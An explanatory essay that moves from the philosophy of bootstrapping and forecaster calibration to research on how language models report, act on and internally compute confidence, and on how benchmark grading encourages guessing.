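The pilot had reason to distrust her fuel calculation because she knew how often other pilots at her altitude get such calculations right. Somebody had checked those pilots' answers against the facts. Horowitz's pilot counts all her own conclusions as correct, without checking them against the facts, and infers that altitude never affects her. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. Their standard example is Roxanne, a driver Jonathan Vogel described in 2000.

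### The driver and her fuel gauge

Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons each time she looks at it:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

On other days the gauge reads "half" or "empty", but she always reaches the third step. After many days she concludes that the gauge is always right and therefore reliable.

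By reliabilist standards, she seems justified throughout. She is justified in believing the first claim because her eyes are reliable, and the second because the gauge is reliable. The third follows by deduction, and her conclusion follows by ordinary induction from a long record, even though she has never compared the gauge with anything else.

It is natural to complain that she argues in a circle. Titelbaum doubts that this is enough to condemn her, because people also rely partly on past perception when they trust their eyes. He objects instead that she cannot lose. An investigation of some claim is "no-lose" if three things are true of the investigator beforehand:

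- She has no justification for the claim.
- She knows that the investigation won't justify her in denying it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates the fault with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester obeys, and all his stories happen to be true. It would be absurd for the king to conclude that the jester is a ladies' man, since he would have heard similar stories either way.

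The same fault appears in the probabilities. Roxanne will record a match every day whether or not the gauge works, so a match cannot make it more likely that the gauge works. Suppose she instead checks the gauge against a dipstick, and a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 90% of the time and a broken one 30% of the time. Each agreement then triples the odds that the gauge works. If she started at even odds, five independent agreements would make her 99.6% confident. A single disagreement would divide the odds by seven, so this test can also count against the gauge.

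According to Jonathan Weisberg, the problem is where Roxanne gets her premises. The gauge readings alone give her no reason to think the gauge is reliable. The readings together with the fuel levels would give her an excellent reason, but she inferred the levels from the readings. Weisberg calls this feedback, and he would ban inductions that depend on it.

### Can reliabilists answer?

Roxanne's bootstrapping is a problem for other theories besides reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is possible on any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before one has reason to think the source reliable. But James van Cleve argued that theories without this feature lead to scepticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains. If people had to show that their eyes were reliable before trusting them, it is hard to see how they could ever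 begin to do so.

Some reliabilists accept Roxanne's conclusion and argue that her reasoning is less bad than it looks. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, instead denies that bootstrapping is a reliable process. People can apply it to any source, and they will always conclude that the source is reliable. If six gauges in ten work, drivers who bootstrap will judge all ten reliable and be wrong about four.

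Vogel had considered this reply and raised three objections to it. The first is that calling Roxanne's process "bootstrapping" is arbitrary, because one could equally call it "reasoning from a reliable gauge", which rarely leads to error. Briesen answers that reliabilists already have to explain which description of a process counts, whatever they say about Roxanne. This is fair, but his defence then depends on an explanation that reliabilists have not agreed on.

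Vogel also asks how a series of reliable steps can add up to an unreliable process. Weisberg's ban places the fault in the final induction. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that more modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism.

The remaining objection is that reliabilists themselves need circular reasoning to answer sceptics. Briesen thinks they need it only against a sceptic who denies that we are justified in believing that our beliefs are justified. If a sceptic denies that we are justified in believing anything about the world, they can reply that a reliable origin may justify a belief without further evidence. If Briesen is right, Roxanne can be justified in believing that her tank is full without being justified in believing that her gauge is reliable.

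One can also block her reasoning by denying that justification always carries over from premises to what follows from them. Roxanne can ignore the possibility that the gauge is wrong when she considers whether the tank is full or half full, but not when she considers whether the gauge is right. This response gives up a principle that most people rely on whenever they make a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution so far is completely satisfactory.

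### Marking one's own answers

A person who checks her answers with the same faculty that produced them is in Roxanne's position. Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, describes someone who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, he judges that it is red and concludes that his eyes got the colour right. After many cards, he concludes that his eyesight is excellent. Stewart Cohen points out that if red things always looked green to him, there would be no reason to expect the test to reveal it.

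Checking one's own work can sometimes be informative. Suppose that Mr Davis, who is bad at carrying hundreds, forgets to carry in one sum out of ten, at random. If he adds 193 and 245 twice, there is an 81% chance that he gets 438 both times and a 1% chance that he gets 338 both times. If his two answers agree, they are about 99% likely to be right, compared with 90% for a single attempt. This is not a no-lose investigation, because his answers might have disagreed. But if he never learnt to carry at all, he will get 338 every time, and the agreement will reassure him even though the answer is wrong.

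Repeating a question can even make an agent worse at judging its own reliability. In Koriat's model, a person could have a 78% chance of wrongly naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Suppose many such people answer twice, drawing a fresh sample of considerations each time. Of those who give the same answer both times, 93% will have said "Sydney". Anyone who treated consistency as a sign of truth would then trust the wrong answer more.

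A useful check must therefore be able to contradict the answer, and it must not be wrong in the same cases as the answer. The same person can produce both. Roxanne reads the gauge and the dipstick with the same eyes, but a fault in her eyes is unlikely to make the two readings agree by accident. She can't test all her faculties at once this way, because she must use some of them to carry out the check.

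### The forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

Forecasters can check their reliability independently by waiting to see what happens, and they can find that they were overconfident. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios, of which only 15% came true, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% came true.

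One might expect a rational forecaster who sees such outcomes to remain open to the possibility that she is badly calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that she can't. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- She is coherent. Her probabilities obey the laws of probability and come from one distribution, fixed at the start, that covers everything she might ever observe.
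- Each day she forecasts an event for the next day, such as rain, by conditioning that distribution on everything she has learnt so far. She forgets nothing and sees every outcome before making her next forecast.
- A checker selects days by any rule that uses only what she knows when she makes the forecast. The rule might select the days when she gives rain about a 30% chance, or every day that follows a wet one.

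If the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between her average forecast and the proportion of wet days among them shrinks to zero. This has probability 1 under her own distribution. The checker must not use a day's own weather when deciding whether to select it, because he could then select only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Count a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0, and subtract the forecast to get the day's error. Given everything she knows when she makes the forecast, she expects this error to be zero, since otherwise she would have made a different forecast. Now divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and add up the results. The expected square of this sum never exceeds

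¼ × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …) = π²/24

A standard theorem about fair games then implies that the sum converges to a finite value with probability 1. That is possible only if the average error tends to zero.

Whether an agent can coherently doubt her own calibration depends on whether she gets feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) considers someone who forecasts many events without learning any outcomes, when the order of the events makes no difference to her. She expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. A quiz contestant who suspects that she is generally overconfident does not regard her answers as independent, because one wrong answer would make her doubt the rest. She can therefore coherently doubt her calibration. With feedback, she would already have corrected for any bias that her record revealed, so she would never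 expect any remaining bias.

Dawid found this disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature she thinks the next day's high is equally likely to be above or below, and 80% of days turn out hotter. However long this goes on, coherence requires her to give the next day an even chance of being hotter than the temperature she names. She also can't coherently recalibrate. If only 20% of her "30%" forecasts come true, she may want to replace the next 30% with 20%. But she already took her record into account when she arrived at 30%, so she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same evidence.

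Dawid observes that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a statistical system for diagnosing patients, because its users would modify or discard it once its predictions clearly failed. He thinks people must treat their own probabilities in the same tentative way, although doing so is incoherent and may not improve their forecasts.

Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's paper, was less troubled. He pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also thought that nobody could write down a distribution covering every discovery she might make, and that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a theorem about the infinite long run. His comments make the theorem less paradoxical but coherence less reassuring. A forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated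 follows from her own probabilities, so it is no evidence that those probabilities are accurate.

### Weather that defeats a forecaster

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any deterministic rule, meaning one in which past outcomes completely determine the next forecast, there is a possible sequence of outcomes on which the rule is not calibrated.

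Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simple recipe for such a sequence: let it snow if and only if the forecast is below 50%. Take a forecaster who, after *r* snowy days out of *n*, gives snow a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is a sensible rule for someone who thinks of snow as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The recipe produces the following weather:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
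|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of snow | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Snow? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The pattern continues forever, so it never snows on days when she gives snow a 50% chance and always snows on days when she gives it less. If she rounded every forecast to 50%, she would be calibrated on this sequence, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence, in which it never snowed.

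In Oakes's own example, the forecast determines the probability of rain, and no forecast matches how often it rains. When the forecast is *x*, the probability of rain is *x* + ½ if *x* is at most ½, and 1 − *x* if it is higher. It then rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 30% of the time after a forecast of 70%.

Belot proves that every forecasting rule fails on typical sequences, in the topologists' sense of "typical", even though coherent forecasters are certain that they will succeed. He imagines two players who build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite run of days. Whatever the first player does, the second can ruin the forecaster's record again at every turn by following the recipe for long enough. However, sequences can be typical in this sense without being likely. Those in which the proportion of snowy days never settles down are also typical, and few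 people would expect the weather to follow one.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can become well calibrated, whatever the weather, by randomising her forecasts. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster picks each forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. Nature may know her method and all her past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather without knowing the result of that day's random pick. Whatever sequence Nature chooses, the probability that the forecaster's calibration error is below any given margin, however small, approaches 1 as the number of days grows.

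A simplified case shows why randomising helps. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between forecasts of 49% and 51% for snow. The weather can no longer depend on which forecast she gives, so in the long run it must snow about equally often after both. If it snows about half the time, she is nearly calibrated. If it snows much more often, she can move to a higher pair of forecasts.

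The general proof first supposes that Nature must announce its strategy, which may be random, before the forecaster plays. She could then work out the probability of snow each day and round it to the nearest point on a fine scale, which would keep her calibration error small. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who may randomise in a finite game of this kind can guarantee as good a result without seeing the opponent's strategy. According to Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the error of such methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

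A forecast must stay secret until anyone who can bring the event about has decided whether to do so. Otherwise, that person can act to make the forecast inaccurate, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains. People, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. A student who forecasts that she will probably pass an examination cannot keep the forecast secret from herself, and she may stop revising because of it.

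### What a good record leaves open

Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather, so her forecasts can be as useless as repeating the year's average chance of rain every day. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and a second forecaster says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. She is less well calibrated than someone who always says 50%, but her forecasts are far more useful to anyone planning a picnic. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that people looking for expertise should use the Brier score, which also rewards forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Lower scores are better, and the second forecaster gets 0.01, while the person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

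Stricter checks can reveal some useless forecasts. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is right on average over all days, over odd days and over even days. Checking just the days that follow two dry ones exposes the problem, because all of those days are wet. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, developed a much stricter criterion and showed that any two sequences of forecasts that meet it must agree in the long run. These forecasts still depend on the information used to make them, so a forecaster with better information may do better.

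No finite test can reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra report a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni's about tests that compare forecasts with outcomes and give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a test has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who forecasts the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does, by randomising her forecasts as before. A good record alone therefore cannot rule out that a forecaster is ignorant, though the theorem shows only that a clever but ignorant forecaster could pass, not that most people with good records are ignorant.

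Even a record that reflects real skill may not carry over to new questions. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident of every diagnosis and is right about 850 of 900 adults and 50 of 100 children. She is right 90% of the time overall, so she is perfectly calibrated. If she moves to a children's hospital, she will still be 90% confident but will be wrong half the time. Checking her record with children separately would have revealed the problem, but if she had never treated a child, there would have been no such record to check.

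Reliabilists face the same difficulty when they define reliability. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that a process is usually called reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs in some relevant range of situations, and that a believer typically cannot tell by reflection alone whether it does. When a woman recognises a maple through her window, the process could be described as using her eyesight or as identifying a tree through glass on a sunny afternoon, and her record may differ between the two. A record may also go out of date, as with weather forecasts, which are better now than they were twenty years ago. To apply a past record to a new case, one must judge that the case is similar in the ways that matter, and the record cannot guarantee that this judgment is correct.

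### Rules that one cannot always tell one is following

If no record can settle the matter, rules of thought that an agent can always tell it is obeying may not help either. Williamson argues in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008) that the only such rules are trivial, such as a rule that nobody could break. He concludes that the search for useful ones, which he calls "operational epistemology", cannot succeed.

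The cold-morning argument shows why people cannot always tell when they are obeying a rule such as "Be confident of something only if your evidence makes it at least 90% likely." A woman may stay confident that a friend is at home while her evidence for this weakens too gradually for her to notice. At some point she is still obeying the rule but is not in a position to know that she is, so obeying it is not luminous.

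Anyone who rejects the margin-for-error premise can resist this argument. Williamson therefore extends it to probabilities, partly to show that it does not depend on a quirk of the ordinary concept of knowledge. Suppose an agent in his row of three worlds follows the rule "Bet that you are at *y* if and only if your evidence makes this at least 40% likely." As with the 40-cent ticket, she ought to bet at *x* and *z* but not at *y*. At *y*, she cannot rule out either of the other worlds, so on her evidence there is a two-thirds chance that she ought to bet, although she ought not to. Dorst would object that rational evidence never has this structure, because the model violates Trust.

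Many philosophers reply that a norm has to be usable as a guide. Telling people to follow their evidence seems to have little point if they can't tell what it supports. On this view, rationality means doing one's best with what one has, so it can't depend on anything one has no access to.

But we cannot always tell when we are following a rule, even if it appeals only to what is within our grasp. "Believe what seems true to you" has this defect too, because how strongly something seems true can also fade by imperceptible steps. Williamson (2014), in *Should Knowledge Come First?*, therefore rejects the demand that a person's justification rest on something fully available to them.

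The reply is right that norms should guide people, but a norm can do this without being operational. Suppose the speed limit is 50 miles per hour and a driver's speedometer may be off by up to 3. If the needle is at 49, she can't tell whether she is obeying the limit. If she aims to keep it at 45, she will obey the limit even if she misreads the needle by a mile per hour or so. She doesn't need to know her exact speed, but she does need some idea of how far off the speedometer could be, and she can't get that by looking at it.

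## Language models' reports of confidence: how accurate they are and how they arise

People who rely on a language model's confidence need to know roughly how far off it could be. They first have to decide what counts as the model's confidence, because researchers measure it in three ways that often give different results.

### Three ways of measuring confidence

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one, usually with some randomness. Early studies of calibration used these probabilities, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Long answers get low probabilities just because they are long, so researchers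 often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is √0.54, or about 0.73.

Token probabilities depend on the wording of an answer as well as its content. If a model is equally likely to write "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", neither answer can have a probability above one half, though both are right.

Another method avoids this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If seven answers in ten name Canberra, in any wording, the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. With seven answers for Canberra and three for Sydney, the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. This method takes a lot of computation, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

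The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer, called verbal confidence, may be a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Users can get it even from models whose developers do not disclose token probabilities.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set the pattern for later research with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format. They also introduced two measures for other questions. For P(True), they showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to the token "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer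 it correctly. P(IK) resembles the feeling of knowing that Hart studied, because it comes before any answer. It generalized only partly to new kinds of question and was less well calibrated on them.

Later studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that verbal confidence could outperform token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). But *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Calling a model well calibrated is therefore uninformative without saying which measure was used.

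### How accurate verbal confidence is

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's ratings that fell on the three numbers it used most often.

| Model | Right answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Most common rating | Top three ratings |
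|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 95 | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 95 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 100 | 92% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 90 | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 90 | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 100 | 90% |

Each model's three most common ratings made up at least 78% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. A user can't tell which of two answers to check first if both are rated 95. These common ratings were also too high. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it reported 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those where it reported 100.

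The Gemini figures are hard to reconcile. The model gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, yet these were hardly more accurate than its answers overall. On a single set of questions, this pattern would limit its AUROC to about 0.57. The reported 0.79 is an average over three sets, but averaging is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Dai and Wang also tried other scales. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 left the ratings clustered near the top, as if the models were still giving their usual numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual one. On that scale, GPT-5.2's meta-*d*′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 1.84 to 1.92. Dai and Wang also report improved M-ratios, but they calculate the numerator and denominator from the same table of confidence and correctness, a practice that Cacioli criticises.

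Overconfidence is common beyond these six models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review the research and conclude that models generally have weak to moderate metacognitive sensitivity. Small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones on hard tasks. Long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them. In one of the studies they review, people lowered their confidence after doing badly on a task, but models struggled to do so.

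### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal does not lower the score.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. The benchmark's previous set of questions was easier for most models. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on that set with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of those questions correctly and about 24% incorrectly.

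Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is 12/21, or about 57%, for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. When the Gemini models don't answer correctly, they nearly always decline or give a partial answer.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. To measure resolution, one would also need to know how many of the declined questions each model could have answered correctly.

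How often a model declines to answer can also change between versions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### More accurate, but no better at separating right from wrong

Cacioli tested whether models that answer more questions correctly also have more informative confidence. The test used four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli measured confidence by token probabilities and used Dayan's measure of information to calculate how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness these probabilities removed.

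| Model | Right answers (TriviaQA) | Uncertainty removed (TriviaQA) | Uncertainty removed (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 48% | 30% | 15% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 56% | 21% | 9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 63% | 15% | 11% |

On TriviaQA, the most accurate model, Gemma, had the least informative confidence. This matters if a system answers only when it is confident. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, Gemma's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, while Llama-3-Instruct's rose from 58% to 83%, overtaking Gemma's.

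Earlier versions of the paper made the stronger claim that ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy. Cacioli withdrew this claim in July 2026 after finding that the program used to mark the answers often missed right answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. It missed 53% of the answers that human markers judged right for one model, but only 26% for another. Correcting this raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 43% to 56% and moved it from first to third in the ranking by how informative its confidence was.

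The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was changed from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and to 0 on Natural Questions. Even −0.8 is weak evidence with only four models, because one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that negative. The data support only the weaker claim that accuracy did not predict how informative a model's confidence was. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, so a model can have a good average and still do poorly on one subject.

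### Whether models act on their confidence

Models learn from human writing, so they could imitate how people express doubt without relying on any doubt of their own. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested what models do instead of what they say, as psychologists do with monkeys.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on some earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that makes good use of its confidence should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman identified these questions from an earlier test. He controlled for clues that anyone could see, such as a question's topic and length.

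Many of the models from 2024 and 2025 passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. The highest correlation between answering correctly in the first test and choosing to answer in the game was 0.3. This is a harsh test because a model could rely fully on its confidence and still do badly if that confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. When Ackerman compared the models' choices with how spread out their token probabilities had been, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

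Models also relied on misleading clues. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended not to pass on questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5 and 9 percentage points on two of the four sets of questions.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model gets a question it has already answered. He tells it that its answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, he compared the results with a version in which he said only that the answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models succeeded on both sets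 of multiple-choice questions in a way that Ackerman could not explain by random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise.

In both games, newer models generally did better. Servajean and Servajean found a simpler kind of control in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. When told that one of two possible answers would be risky to give, these models gave it less readily. But their confidence ratings reflected only part of the information available for judging their answers.

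### How Gemma produces a confidence rating

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked inside Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to find out how it arrives at the confidence it reports. They gave it trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose a level of confidence for each answer. Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about whether its answers were correct.

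A model like Gemma processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called activations, using information from that token and earlier ones but not from later ones. In the prompt, a line break comes straight after the answer, followed by the request for a confidence rating and a colon, after which the model writes its rating. Kumaran and colleagues considered whether Gemma computes its confidence at the colon, after the request, or computes it at the line break and stores the result, even though nothing before that point mentions confidence.

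They tested these possibilities by interfering with the activations:

1. **Steering.** They found a direction in the activations that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and pushed the activations along it. At the line break, this raised or lowered the rating most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it did nothing.
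2. **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring the line break brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers.
3. **Swapping.** They took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect, so the line break must carry information about confidence as well as about the answer.

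The first two experiments show that confidence affects the line break before it affects the colon. To trace the route between them, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and blocked the flow of information between chosen positions in the text. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking the flow from the question and answer to the colon changed it in only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the flow from the answer to the line break changed it in about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

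This cannot be the only route, because each blockage left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that storing confidence and reading it out later is the main mechanism but not the only one. They found similar results in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering.

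Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored signal only repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the place where Gemma had begun to produce its answer did not change the rating. They infer that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing it.

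The signal seems to contain information beyond the token probabilities, but that doesn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate. In the same experiments, average token probability predicted which answers were right slightly better than the ratings did. Some of what affects Gemma's ratings may have little to do with whether its answers are right.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

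A model may judge whether it recognises a person or thing before it answers a question about them. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that researchers have identified circuits that help models distinguish known names from unknown ones. Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers described one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

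By default, a factual question activates a group of features that leads Haiku to decline to answer. (A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognisable concept.) If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress this group. For example, Michael Jordan's name suppresses the refusal while a separate process retrieves his sport, so Haiku says that he plays basketball. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, nothing suppresses the refusal and Haiku declines. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed that Batkin played chess.

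Recognition and recall are separate, so one can succeed when the other fails. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to keep Haiku from declining to answer, although it could not recall any of his papers. People make a similar mistake when familiar words in a question make them feel that they know the answer.

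Javier Ferrando and colleagues found a related mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). By steering a model's activations along certain directions, they could make it refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They found these directions in the model before chat training, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that training a model to decline questions makes use of an internal signal of familiarity it already has.

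The familiarity check affects whether a model answers, and the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found rates the answer after the model gives it. A model could therefore answer because it recognises a name and then give that answer a low rating, which a user would see only by asking for it.

### Why grading encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, they point out, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says it doesn't know has no chance. Developers who want high scores will therefore favour models that guess.

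They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

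points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, all-or-nothing | Expected score, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another answers only 70, declining the other 30, and gets 68 right. All-or-nothing grading puts the first ahead, 80 to 68. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores 80 − 60 = 20 and the second 68 − 6 = 62.

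Artificial Analysis' net score deducts one point for each error, so it has the same form, with a threshold of 50%. Other leaderboards still reward guessing. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, although it also calculates calibration error from the models' stated confidence and stresses that this measure is important.

The penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but it doesn't help a model identify which of its answers are guesses. If a model's confidence were the same for right and wrong answers, it could do no better than to answer everything or nothing. Better grading also wouldn't remove every error. Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, even a well-calibrated model must assign some probability to false statements.

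Later training can also damage a model's calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and found that the error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Liu and colleagues likewise list training on human feedback among the causes of overconfidence.

### Training models to report their confidence

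Training can also improve a model's reports. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in each answer to an arithmetic problem. Its stated confidence was well calibrated on problems like those in training and moderately well calibrated on different ones.

Newer methods train models that reason before they answer. In the usual setup, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model writes out its reasoning, then an answer, then the probability that the answer is right. If training rewards only right answers, the stated probability has no effect on the reward, so the reward does not encourage accurate probabilities.

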